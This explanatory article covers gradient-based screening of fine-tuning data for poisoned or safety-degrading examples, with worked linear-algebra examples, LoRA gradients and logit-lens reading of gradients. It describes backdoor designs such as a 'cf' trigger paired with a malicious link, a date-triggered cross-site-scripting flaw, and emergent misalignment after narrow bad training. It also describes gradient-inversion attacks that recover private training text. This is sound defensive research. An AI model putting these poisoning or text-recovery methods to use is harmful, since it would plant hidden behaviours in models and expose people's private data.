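# Using gradients to screen fine-tuning data for harmful or poisoned examples

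## What fine-tuning data can do to a model, and what a gradient records

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further. A company that wants a model to answer legal questions or write in its house style collects thousands of examples and fine-tunes a model on them, which costs far less than training one from scratch. The examples often come from public datasets, outside contractors or other models. Usually nobody reads them all, and a small number of bad ones can change the model's behaviour a lot. Gradient screening is a family of methods for finding those bad examples before training starts. For each example, the screener computes how training on it would change the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and judges the example by that change.

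### Training on prompts and responses

A fine-tuning example is usually a pair: a prompt, and the response that the developer wants the model to give. Software cuts both into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The loss is a measure of how badly those predictions fit the actual text. For a single token it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. For a whole example $z$ the losses add up:

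$$\ell(z;\theta) = -\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{response}} \log p_\theta(\text{token}_t \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The sum covers only the response tokens, which are called the trained-on tokens. The usual reason, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the model should learn to answer, not to predict the user's question, and that counting the prompt can lead it to memorise prompts. This convention may not be the best one. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) compared weightings on five models and got the best results with some weight on the prompt as well. The convention is also awkward for screening, because if an attacker puts a suspicious word in the prompt, the loss does not count that word. The word then affects the gradient only indirectly, by changing how the model processes the response.

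### Four kinds of bad data

The most obvious kind of harmful fine-tuning data is openly harmful text, such as a user asking how to build a bomb and the assistant explaining. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, mixed between 25 and 100 unsafe question-and-answer pairs into passages from books, for 5,000 examples in all. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 learned a moderate amount of harmful behaviour from this. Most toxicity filters would catch the unsafe pairs, and so would a human reader, whose only difficulty would be having to read 5,000 rows to find as few as 25.

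Backdoor poison is text that someone adds to the training data so that the model behaves in a chosen way only when the input contains a chosen trigger. One test attack in *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the meaningless token "cf" in the question and ends the answer with an invitation to click on a malicious link. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to refuse harmful questions unless a trigger followed them. Such a model passes ordinary safety tests because the testers do not know the trigger. Adding clean data does little to prevent the attack. Souly and colleagues found that success depends on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the dataset.

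A reader could catch the backdoor with the link, but others are harder to spot. Bowen and colleagues built one from requests for web application code. The answer is secure if the prompt gives the year as 2024, but contains a cross-site scripting flaw (a hole that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser) if the year is 2025. To catch this, a reader needs to know web security and notice that the flaws depend on the date. Of the GPT models they tested, only GPT-4o mini learned this backdoor, and only at the highest dose. Zhao and colleagues also include an attack triggered by a biblical prose style, which a reader can't find by looking for an odd word.

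Safety-degrading examples look harmless. One asks the model to "List 3 planets in our solar system" and gives the answer "Mercury, Venus, and Earth". In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found it in Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset, among the rows whose gradients most resembled those of harmful text. Fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama model on a hundred such rows made it far more willing to answer harmful requests than fine-tuning it on a hundred random rows did. Toxicity filters don't help because they are designed to flag clearly harmful content, as Li, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*. A careful human reviewer would also pass the row, since nothing in the text reveals its effect on the model.

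Narrow bad data is wrong in one limited way but does damage well outside it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that confidently endorses stopping prescribed medication on one's own. After training on several thousand answers like this, a model may also give malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to medicine. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and first saw it in models trained on insecure code, such as a line that opens a file to every user of a computer.

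Crude errors in fine-tuning data are easier for a reader to catch than subtle ones. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers are often absurd, such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contain more technical detail, and only someone who knows the field would catch them. Training on either kind caused broad misalignment, slightly more so with the subtle errors. Even a specialist who recognizes an answer as wrong can't tell from reading it how broadly training on it will affect the model's behavior.

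### The gradient as a proposed change

Training has two phases for each example. The forward pass runs the text through the model's layers and ends with the loss. The backward pass then works from the loss back through the layers and computes, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. All these numbers together are the gradient, which mathematicians write $\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$. One step of training on $z$ alone changes the weights to

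$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Strictly speaking the gradient points in the direction that makes the loss worse, and training steps the other way. The sign cancels when one compares two examples, so it does no harm to think of the per-example gradient as a proposed change to the weights: the direction in which the model would move if it trained on this example and nothing else. The change remains a proposal because the screener computes it and then leaves the weights alone.

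Actual fine-tuning averages the gradients from a batch of examples, usually rescales them, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps. The weights change along the way, which changes the gradients too. A gradient taken at the start is therefore a prediction based on the first step. He and colleagues, who rely on it, acknowledge that it captures only some of the effects of training.

Many developers also leave most of the weights frozen. In LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, the developer keeps each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer uses $W + BA$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but LoRA at the setting Zhao and colleagues use trains only about 33,000 numbers for it. The gradient used for screening doesn't have to come from the weights being trained. Zhao and colleagues always take the gradient of the output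 layer, the last matrix of the model, which turns its internal state into a score for every token, whichever weights the later fine-tuning will update.

Since the weights of a layer form a matrix, the gradient for that layer is a matrix of the same shape, with one proposed change for each weight. Two properties of matrices, rank and singular values, come up constantly in this field, and small examples are enough to show them:

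$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\-3&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_3=\begin{pmatrix}2.4&3.8\\0.2&2.4\end{pmatrix}$$

$M_1$ is an outer product: multiply every entry of $(2,1)$ by every entry of $(1,2)$ and the result is this table. Its second column is just twice its first, so it contains only one independent direction, and its rank is 1. In $M_2$ neither column is a multiple of the other, and the rank is 2. The same is true of $M_3$, but there the second direction hardly matters, and the rank gives no hint of that. The singular values do. They measure how much of a matrix lies along each independent direction, and they come to 5 and 0 for $M_1$, 5 and 5 for $M_2$, and 5 and 1 for $M_3$. (Their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries, which is a handy check: 25, 50 and 26.)

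Real gradients tend to look like $M_3$ on a much larger scale. In a model with seven billion weights, the output layer's gradient could spread over thousands of directions, but Zhao and colleagues found that its 16 largest singular values account for nearly all of it.

### Screening a dataset

A screener first chooses a reference model in which to compute the gradients. This can be the model to be fine-tuned or a smaller stand-in. The screener then runs one forward and one backward pass on each example and stores its gradient, or a compressed version, without updating the weights. Because the weights stay the same, the order of the examples makes no difference. The screener then turns each gradient into a score. Some methods compare it with the gradients of a target set, a small collection of known harmful examples, while others use only properties of the gradient itself, such as its singular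 values. Finally, the screener removes the examples with the worst scores or hands them to a person for review.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) applied this to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. Their reference model was Qwen 3 0.6B, very small by current standards, and their target set held 43,469 unsafe responses. Computing the gradients took about an hour on eight H100 processors. They removed the 20% of examples closest to the target set, about 188,000, trained three other small models on the rest, and then attacked those models to test whether they had become safer.

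The 20% figure is a choice, because nobody knows how much of Tulu 3 is bad. Zhao and colleagues instead look for a natural gap in the distribution of scores and cut there, which works if the bad examples' scores form a separate cluster.

A gradient is worth computing only if it adds information about how the text affects a model, because the screener already has the text and a text filter takes less compute. If all we could learn from a gradient was that a row contains insecure code, we could learn the same thing faster by reading the row. Reddy and colleagues argue for gradients for this reason. They want a signal for how an example changes the model, whatever it looks like on the surface.

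There is good evidence that reading fine-tuning data is not always enough to tell what it will do to a model. *DataShield* (2026) reports that training on all of Alpaca severely damaged the safety of Qwen2.5 but did no obvious harm to Llama 3. Since the text was the same, no verdict based on the text alone can be right for both models. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that the first training step on insecure code pushes a model harder toward broad misalignment than a step on the same code with an educational framing. A reader could see the framing too, but would have to know beforehand that it matters.

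Screening examples by reading their text can still work, though. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) removed bad-advice examples according to various scores and retrained the model to see which scores had picked out the examples that cause the damage. Scores that estimate each example's influence on the model worked, and so did a rating of how harmful the text was. Reading can also catch more than moderation filters do. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) gave a language-model classifier extra signals about what the data was likely to do to a model, then used it to clean UltraChat, a chat dataset that already passes OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. The cleaned data often caused less misalignment than the original.

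Paulo and colleagues also found that influence scores work best for the model used to compute them, as one would expect if the scores reflect an effect on that particular model. This is a reason for caution about using small models as stand-ins for larger ones, although the filter of Reddy and colleagues did carry over from one model family to others.

### Measuring whether a screen works

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a model produces the harmful or planted output. Screeners train one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, then compare the two rates. The rate depends heavily on what counts as success. He et al. trained a Llama model on 100 openly harmful examples and then gave it 520 harmful instructions. The rate was 95.3% when every answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 65.8% when only answers that GPT-3.5 rated as fully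 harmful counted.

A filter's recall is the share of bad examples that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad. Zhao and colleagues ran their method on WebQA, a set of 3,401 training questions of which a tenth contained the "cf" backdoor. It flagged all 340 poisoned rows, a recall of 100%, but its precision was only about 56% because it also flagged roughly 270 clean rows. On the same data, GraCeFul, an earlier method that sorts gradients into clusters, missed 39 poisoned rows but flagged no clean ones. The attack success rate was 85% with no filter and zero after either filter. The 39 rows that GraCeFul missed were evidently too few to plant the backdoor, which fits the finding of Souly and colleagues that an attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples to work.

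Both measures depend on the score cutoff the screener chooses, but AUC does not. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of bad examples caught against the share of good ones flagged. It equals the probability that a random bad example scores above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUC is convenient for comparing methods, but a high AUC can make a screen look more useful than it is when bad examples are rare. For example, if a screen catches 80% of bad examples and wrongly flags 20% of good ones, then in a dataset of 5,000 examples with 25 bad ones, it flags 20 bad examples and 995 good ones. Only about one flagged example in fifty is bad.

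## How one example's gradient splits into token-by-token pieces

For a single training example, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of pieces, one for each token. Each piece is the outer product of two vectors: the hidden state that enters the layer in the forward pass, and the error vector that reaches the layer's output in the backward pass. A screener can therefore see what each token contributes to the change the example would make to the matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an example of 50 tokens, the vectors contain about 410,000 numbers, which are enough to reproduce all 16.8 million entries of the gradient exactly.

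### From one weight to the whole matrix

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices that all work the same way. The layer takes a token's hidden state $x$, a row of numbers, and multiplies it by the matrix $W$ to get $z = xW$. Entry $b$ of the output is

$$z_b = \sum_a x_a W_{ab}$$

The weight $W_{ab}$ affects only $z_b$, and raising it by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises $z_b$ by $\varepsilon x_a$. Entry $\delta_b$ of the error vector is the rate at which the loss rises with $z_b$, so the loss goes up by $\varepsilon x_a \delta_b$. The gradient for this one weight is therefore

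$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ab}} = x_a\,\delta_b$$

Each entry of the gradient matrix is one entry of $x$ times one entry of $\delta$, so the matrix is the outer product $x^\top\delta$, where $\top$ turns the row $x$ into a column. Its rank is one, or zero if either vector is zero.

The layer applies the same $W$ to every token. Changing a weight changes the output at every position, and the effects on the loss add up:

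$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^\top \delta_i = X^\top \Delta$$

In the second form, $X$ and $\Delta$ are the hidden states and error vectors stacked into two tables with one row per token. The formula is exact. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) builds on it to turn gradients back into words.

Two tokens in a layer with three inputs and three outputs are enough for an example by hand. Let the first have $x_1=(1,0,2)$ and $\delta_1=(0.5,-0.5,0)$, and the second $x_2=(0,1,0)$ and $\delta_2=(0,0.2,-0.2)$. Then

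$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5&0\\0&0&0\\1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0.2&-0.2\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5&0\\0&0.2&-0.2\\1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The third row is twice the first, but the second row is not a multiple of either, so the rank is 2.

Now change the second hidden state to $x_2 = 2x_1 = (2,0,4)$ and leave both error vectors alone. The common factor comes out of the sum:

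$$G = x_1^\top\delta_1 + 2x_1^\top\delta_2 = x_1^\top(\delta_1+2\delta_2) = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.1&-0.4\\0&0&0\\1&-0.2&-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The two tokens' contributions combine into one rank-one matrix. A single token with hidden state $(1,0,2)$ and error $(0.5,-0.1,-0.4)$ would produce the same matrix, so no one could tell from $G$ alone whether it came from one token or two.

The singular values of $G$ generally differ from the sizes of the tokens' pieces, because singular directions must be perpendicular to each other and the tokens' error vectors need not be. In the first example, the two pieces have sizes 1.58 and 0.28 (the length of the hidden state times the length of the error), while the singular values are 1.59 and 0.24.

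The token pieces also make gradients cheaper to compare. To measure how far two gradients point the same way, a screener multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products, which gives their inner product. For two single-token pieces, as *AlphaToken* (2026) shows, this reduces to two ordinary dot products:

$$\langle x^\top\delta,\; x'^\top\delta'\rangle = (x\cdot x')\,(\delta\cdot\delta')$$

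Two pieces have a nonzero inner product only if their hidden states and their errors both have nonzero dot products. The tokens in the first example have slightly opposed errors, with a dot product of −0.1, but their hidden states are perpendicular, so the inner product of their pieces is zero. The inner product of two whole examples' gradients is the sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each example. For two 50-token examples and a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, computing this sum takes about 20 million multiplications, whereas building just one of the two gradient matrices takes about 840 million.

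### How high the rank can go

A sum of $n$ matrices of rank one has rank at most $n$. Katz and colleagues state this as a lemma for language models, where an example of $n$ tokens gives each weight matrix a gradient of rank at most $n$. The rank falls below $n$ when some hidden states or some error vectors are linear combinations of others. *Low-Rank Learning by Design* (2024) gives the general rule that the rank of $X^\top\Delta$ can't exceed the rank of $X$ or the rank of $\Delta$. The rank also can't exceed the matrix's smaller dimension, so the token count no longer limits the rank once it is larger than that dimension.

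Below that limit, the sum still holds much of the information about its tokens. In the first example above, the columns of $G$ can be combined to give $(1,0,2)$ or $(0,1,0)$, the two hidden states, but not $(1,0,0)$. *DAGER* (2024) used this test to attack federated learning, where organisations train a shared model by exchanging gradients instead of private text. With a batch of 32 sentences, containing 391 tokens, checking the first layer of GPT-2 cut the candidates for the opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300. Checking the second layer left exactly the correct 32. With 64 sentences from film reviews, the attack recovered almost nothing from GPT-2, which has a width of 768, but nearly all of the text from Llama-2 7B, which has a width of 4,096. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) likewise reports that long texts and large batches push these gradients toward full rank, which makes them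 hard to separate.

Repeated occurrences of a word usually have different hidden states because, as Katz and colleagues point out, the model also encodes each token's position. The exception is the first layer of Llama and many other models, which add position inside the attention computation. As *DAGER* notes, the vectors going into that layer are the same wherever a word appears, so the pieces for every "the" in the text merge in the first attention matrices. In later layers, the hidden states reflect the different text around each occurrence, so the pieces separate.

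Hidden states can also be nearly parallel, or one token can outweigh all the rest, and then the rank is a poor guide. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined the matrix with the strongest training signal in each of two models. In layer 6 of Qwen3-8B, a single entry of the hidden state carried 92% of the energy (the sum of squares) going into the matrix, and the weights attached to that entry carried 91% of the gradient's energy. The corresponding share of the gradient's energy in Llama-3.1-8B was 97%. A gradient with 91% of its energy in one row or column is close to rank one, however many tokens contributed to it. In the typical matrices the paper gives for comparison, the largest entry carried 30% to 37%. The section on low rank discusses how such concentration affects a screen.

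All of this applies to the raw gradient. Popular training algorithms such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, and Katz and colleagues note that this alters the rank. Even when the gradient is a sum of token pieces, the final weight change need not be one.

### The output layer

The backward pass starts at the output layer, where the error vector has a simple formula. This layer gives every token $k$ in the vocabulary a score $s_k$, and the model turns scores into probabilities by $p_k = e^{s_k}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. If $y$ is the token that really came next, the loss is

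$$\ell = -\log p_y = -s_y + \log\sum_j e^{s_j}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $s_k$ is $p_k$, and the first term contributes $-1$ when $k$ is the correct token. So the error is $p_k$ for every wrong token and $p_y-1$ for the correct one. As a vector, the error is $p - e_y$, where $e_y$ is 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the model gives them probabilities $p=(0.7,0.2,0.1)$, and the third is correct. The error is $(0.7,0.2,-0.9)$. The piece for this token is the outer product of that error and the hidden state $h$ from which the model made the prediction. Adding up the pieces for a whole example gives the formula that Zhao and colleagues use:

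$$\nabla_W \ell = \sum_{t} (p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top$$

They write vectors as columns and give the matrix one row per vocabulary token, so the error comes first and the outer product is the transpose of the earlier one. A training step subtracts the gradient, so in the example it adds a multiple of $0.9h$ to the third token's row and subtracts multiples of $0.7h$ and $0.2h$ from the other two. The next time the model reaches a similar hidden state, the third token will score higher.

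If the model had already predicted the third token well, with $p=(0.005,0.005,0.99)$, the error would be $(0.005,0.005,-0.01)$. Its length is about 0.012, compared with 1.16 before, so the piece is about 95 times smaller for a hidden state of the same length. In general, the length of the error lies between $1-p_y$ and $1.41(1-p_y)$. A token that the model predicts with near certainty therefore adds almost nothing to the output-layer gradient, and a long response can consist mostly of such tokens. The large pieces come from tokens where the text departs from what the model would have written. Another model would assign different probabilities, so the same text would have its large pieces at different tokens.

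The backward pass then multiplies $p-e_y$ by the output matrix, which converts an error over the vocabulary into an error over the hidden state. Katz and colleagues show that the result is a weighted sum of the matrix's token vectors, with the correct token's vector weighted by $p_y-1$ and the others by their probabilities. This step also loses most of the original error. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary but only 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, so the multiplication maps most of the larger space's dimensions to zero.

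In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that 95–99% of the gradient's norm (its length) is lost at this step in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The surviving part still has between 14% and 31% of the original length, because it is perpendicular to the lost part and, by Pythagoras, their squared lengths add up to the square of the original. This agrees with the cosine similarities of 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi report between the surviving part and the full error. The reduction is still severe, and it affects the gradient of every layer below the output layer. The output layer's own gradient contains the model's error over the whole vocabulary.

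### Tokens that do not count in the loss

Fine-tuning usually counts only the response in the loss, but the prompt still contributes to the gradient in most of the model because of attention. In the output layer, its contribution is nearly zero.

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain attention and an MLP. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, while the MLP uses two or three matrices to process each token separately. If a prompt token's hidden state changes in a lower layer, attention in higher layers carries that change to the positions where the model predicts the response. The change affects the loss, so the prompt token has a nonzero error vector and its own piece of the gradient, even though the loss doesn't include the model's prediction of that token.

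No information moves between tokens after the last attention step, so the last MLP's output at a prompt token affects only the prediction of the next token. If the loss doesn't count that prediction, the error vector for that prompt token is zero.

An example with a 40-token prompt and an 8-token response has 8 predicting positions. The model predicts the first response token at the last prompt token, the second at the first response token, and so on. The final response token is only a target, so the other 47 tokens can affect the loss as inputs.

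| Weight matrix | Tokens that can contribute a piece | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | the 8 predicting positions | 8 |
| Last MLP | the 8 predicting positions | 8 |
| Last attention, query matrix | the 8 predicting positions | 8 |
| Last attention, key and value matrices | all 47 | 47 |
| Attention and MLP matrices in lower layers | all 47 | 47 |

(In attention, the query matrix prepares the token that collects information, and the key and value matrices prepare the tokens it collects from.)

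When the loss covers only one token, the last MLP's gradient has rank one. Katz and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 models and Llama-2 7B with 100 short factual prompts, computing the loss only on the token that followed each prompt. In every layer except the last, the rank of the gradient for the MLP's first matrix equalled the number of tokens in the prompt more than 98.5% of the time, and was occasionally one or two lower. In the last layer the rank was one, as predicted.

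Even when the gradient has full rank, some tokens contribute much more to it than others. Katz and colleagues computed the gradient that would make GPT-2 medium complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". In one middle layer, the error vectors for "Messi" and "for" both had length 0.165, while those for the other four tokens (the model splits "Lionel" into three) had lengths between 0.026 and 0.067. Those two tokens accounted for 88% of the total squared length. Across many prompts in a larger GPT-2, the large errors were at the subject of the sentence in the first layers and at the last prompt token in somewhat later layers. Most of the other errors were close to zero.

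This affects which layer a screener should use. Zhao and colleagues use the output layer, where the tokens of the malicious link in the answer have their own pieces but the trigger "cf" in the middle of the question does not. In a lower layer, the trigger would also have a piece, but so would every other word of the question.

### LoRA gradients

LoRA's two small matrices have gradients of their own, which contain less information than the gradient of the full matrix. Papers on LoRA usually write hidden states as columns, with the weights on the left, so that the layer computes $(W + sBA)x$ for a fixed scaling factor $s$. In that notation the full gradient is $G=\sum_i \delta_i x_i^\top$. Small changes to $B$ and $A$ alter the layer's effective weights by $s(dB\,A + B\,dA)$, and working out what each does to the loss gives

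$$\nabla_B\,\ell = s\,G A^\top \qquad\qquad \nabla_A\,\ell = s\,B^\top G$$

Training normally starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the adapter has no effect at first. When $B=0$, the gradient of $A$ is zero, as Zhang and colleagues prove for a single example with the loss on its response, so only $B$ has a nonzero gradient. $B$ has $r$ columns, where $r$ is the rank the developer chose for the adapter, so its gradient has rank at most $r$. Zhao and colleagues set $r$ to 4, so the rank is at most 4 whether the example has ten tokens or a thousand.

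Putting the sum over tokens into the first formula shows what goes missing:

$$\nabla_B\,\ell = s\sum_i \delta_i\,(A x_i)^\top$$

Each token keeps its whole error vector, but $A$ reduces its hidden state to $r$ numbers, which can lose information. In the earlier example, let $r=1$, $s=1$ and $A=(1,1,0)$. Then $Ax_1$ and $Ax_2$ are both 1, so the gradient of $B$ is $\delta_1+\delta_2=(0.5,-0.3,-0.2)$, which merges two tokens that were separate in the full gradient. With $A=(1,0,0)$, the second token would contribute nothing because $Ax_2=0$.

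*Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) makes the related point that $A$ acts more as a random projection than as a store of knowledge. A screen can still work with a random $A$. Zhang and colleagues prove that $A^\top A$, averaged over random initializations, is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the inner product of two examples' $B$-gradients is on average proportional to the inner product of their full gradients. With a small $r$, however, the comparison can be far off for any single draw of $A$, and it is meaningless unless both examples' gradients are computed with the same $A$.

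The zero gradient of $A$ is easy to overlook. In *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied methods that use gradients at the start of training to pick out the most important adapter weights. In their Qwen2.5-3B set-up, roughly 13.4 million of the 29.9 million adapter weights belonged to $A$ and scored exactly zero, so those methods could pick only from $B$. This made it unfair to compare them with a random selection from both matrices.

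The problem goes away after the first update, when $B$ is no longer zero. It also doesn't arise with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that initializes both matrices from the model's existing weights. In both cases, the gradient of $A$ contains the full-length hidden states, paired with shortened errors. The attack in *DAGER* requires those hidden states to recover text, so the paper tested it on a rank-256 LoRA adapter that had already trained for three epochs, where it recovered about 95% of the text.

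## Turning a gradient back into words

Each token's contribution to the gradient is an outer product of two vectors, and there are two different ways to get text out of them. Vocabulary projection, which comes from interpretability research, scores a vector against every token in the model's vocabulary and lists the highest-scoring ones. Exact recovery, which privacy researchers developed as an attack, tests which tokens could have produced the gradient and can often reconstruct the whole training text.

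### Reading a vector through the output layer

The output layer contains one vector $u_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model takes the dot product of $u_k$ with the final hidden state, after a normalization step that rescales the hidden state. A researcher can put any other vector $v$ of the same length through the same calculation:

$$s_k = u_k \cdot \text{norm}(v)$$

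The tokens with the highest scores are the words that $v$ stands for. This method is called the logit lens, and the blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 to look at a model's intermediate hidden states. Katz and colleagues extended it to gradients and, as far as they knew, were the first to do so.

The method uses the MLP, whose first matrix $W_1$ expands a hidden state into a wider row of neurons, usually four times as wide. Its second matrix $W_2$ turns the neurons' activations back into a vector of the original width. The output layer can only score vectors of that width, so the method projects the hidden state going into $W_1$ and the error vector for $W_2$. This also means projecting far fewer vectors than if every neuron's gradient were projected. In GPT-2 medium, each MLP matrix has 4,096 neurons, but for a six-token prompt their gradients are all combinations of the same six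 vectors.

### Imprint and shift

Suppose the model takes one training step on a single token. Let $x$ be the hidden state entering $W_1$ and $\delta^{(1)}$ the error at its output. The step subtracts $\eta\,x^\top\delta^{(1)}$, so the weights leading into neuron $j$ change by

$$-\eta\,\delta^{(1)}_j\,x^\top$$

The update adds a positive or negative multiple of the same hidden state $x$ to each neuron's weights. If $x$ occurs again, the input to neuron $j$ differs from before by $-\eta\,\lVert x\rVert^2\,\delta^{(1)}_j$, so the neuron is more or less responsive to it. Katz and colleagues call this the imprint.

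In $W_2$, let $a$ be the row of neuron activations going in and $\delta^{(2)}$ the error at the output. The weights leading out of neuron $j$ change by $-\eta\,a_j\,\delta^{(2)}$. When the same activations come in again, the changes from all the neurons add up, and the layer's output moves by

$$-\eta\,\lVert a\rVert^2\,\delta^{(2)}$$

Some activations are positive and others negative, but this sum uses their squares, so all the neurons shift the output in the same direction, opposite the error vector.

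The backward pass starts from the weighted sum of token vectors described earlier, and reversing its sign gives the direction of the shift:

$$-\delta^{(2)} \approx (1-p_y)\,u_y \;-\; \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,u_k$$

In the earlier three-token example, the shift adds 0.9 of the correct token's vector and subtracts 0.7 and 0.2 of the other two. The formula ignores the final normalization and is most accurate near the top of the model. Transformers have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so the same vector also reaches the lower layers, mixed with contributions from the layers in between.

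Training subtracts the error vector, so the tokens it promotes are the ones with the lowest scores in that vector. The tokens it suppresses have the highest scores.

### From Barcelona to Paris

GPT-2 medium completes "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Barcelona". For the edit to "Paris", Katz and colleagues read the gradient's pieces in layer 14 of 24:

| Prompt token | Hidden state copied into $W_1$: top words | Error vector at $W_2$: bottom words |
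|---|---|---|
| L | the | Paris, Paris, ienne |
| ion | fall, fish, wood | France, ée, É |
| el | Cruz, McC, Esp | Libyan, Libya, France |
| Messi | Jr, Junior, Sr | vu, igmat, tain |
| plays | football, golf, alongside | Paris, hotels, Merit |
| for | Team, team, a | Paris, Paris, Copenhagen |

("Paris" can occur twice because the vocabulary has separate tokens for the word with and without a space before it.)

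The middle column shows what the model's states represent as it reads the prompt. At "plays" they relate to sports, and at "for" they indicate that a team comes next. Training imprints these states on $W_1$, and the right-hand column shows $W_2$ shifting toward Paris and things French. Together, these changes train the layer to produce something like "Paris" when its input looks like "a team comes next".

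The error vector for "Messi" is much harder to interpret. It is one of the two longest, but its lowest-scoring entries are meaningless fragments. Katz and colleagues suggest that changes at the last token of a subject may alter information that attention later carries to other positions, which would explain why the vector doesn't look like an answer. The vector makes up almost half of the total squared length, so a large part of the change has no readable meaning.

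In Llama-2 7B, the same edit shows both the shift toward the new answer and the shift away from the old one. At "for", in roughly the upper half of the model, "Paris" ranks second-lowest, above only an empty token. "Barcelona", the answer the model would have given, ranks at the top, joined in some layers by "Argentina", its second choice. "France" appears near the bottom at the last token of Messi's name. In another edit, meant to change Eddy Cue's employer from Apple to the BBC, "BBC" ranks third from the bottom at the last prompt token, and "Apple" is often at the top.

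### How reliable the words are

To test whether this holds in general, Katz and colleagues took 100 prompts with replacement answers from CounterFact, a dataset for testing edits to a model's factual knowledge. They ran one backward pass per prompt in GPT-2 models and Llama-2 7B. At the last prompt token, the error vector ranked the new answer among the least probable tokens in most layers of every model. They plot this rank by layer but don't count how often the new answer comes last. In the last layers, the model's original answer tended toward the most probable end of the ranking, but less sharply.

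In the first few layers, the method produces unrelated fragments instead of "Paris" and related words, just as the ordinary logit lens gives poor results on early hidden states. Early layers may represent words differently, in a form that needs translation before the output layer can score it. Researchers have trained such translations for hidden states, but Katz and colleagues used the method without one and left open whether gradients need it.

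Very short error vectors cause a different problem, because they all project to about the same meaningless words. GPT-2's normalization adds a fixed vector, which is all that remains when the input is close to zero. Even a vector of zeros therefore produces a ranking, with "VIDIA" and "advertisement" near the bottom, and a reader who ignores the vectors' lengths could mistake "VIDIA" for a finding. Scaling each vector up before projecting it helps, although the vectors that were very short still hardly change the model. In an edit that teaches GPT-2 XL that Pikachu is a type of "music", scaling makes the target word appear at many more positions.

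The best evidence that the words reflect what training does is an experiment that skips the backward pass. If the shift mostly adds the target's token vector to $W_2$, one should be able to add it by hand. Katz and colleagues ran the prompt forward once, took the activations at its last token, and added the outer product of those activations and the target's token vector to $W_2$ in layer 35 of GPT-2 XL. Over 1,000 edits, the results are close to those of fine-tuning the same layer:

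| | Gives the new answer | Gives it for paraphrases | Accuracy on related facts that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% | 0.4% | 11.2% |
| Fine-tuning layer 35 | 100% | 46.1% | 5.6% |
| Adding the target's vector by hand | 99.4% | 41.6% | 6.0% |

Both methods also have the side effect of roughly halving accuracy on related facts. ROME, a specialised editing method, also reached 99.4%, but it did better on paraphrases (71.9%) and barely changed accuracy on related facts.

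All of this concerns one prompt, a loss on one token, and one plain training step, but a row of fine-tuning data might have a 300-token response. Near the top of the model, each position that predicts a response token should shift toward that token, but a screener can already see those tokens by reading the row. The contrast with the model's own prediction is more interesting. If a response to a dangerous request opens with "Sure" where the model would have refused, the projection should show "Sure" going up and the opening of a refusal going down. The forward pass already gives the model's probabilities, so a screener can find this contrast without computing a gradient.

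Projection can add information in the lower layers and at the prompt tokens, where it might show which part of the prompt the model will learn to associate with the new behaviour. But the error vector at a prompt token combines the errors from all 300 response tokens. With a single target, the vector often projects to "Paris". It may not stay readable with hundreds of targets, which the experiments don't test.

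### Recovering the exact text

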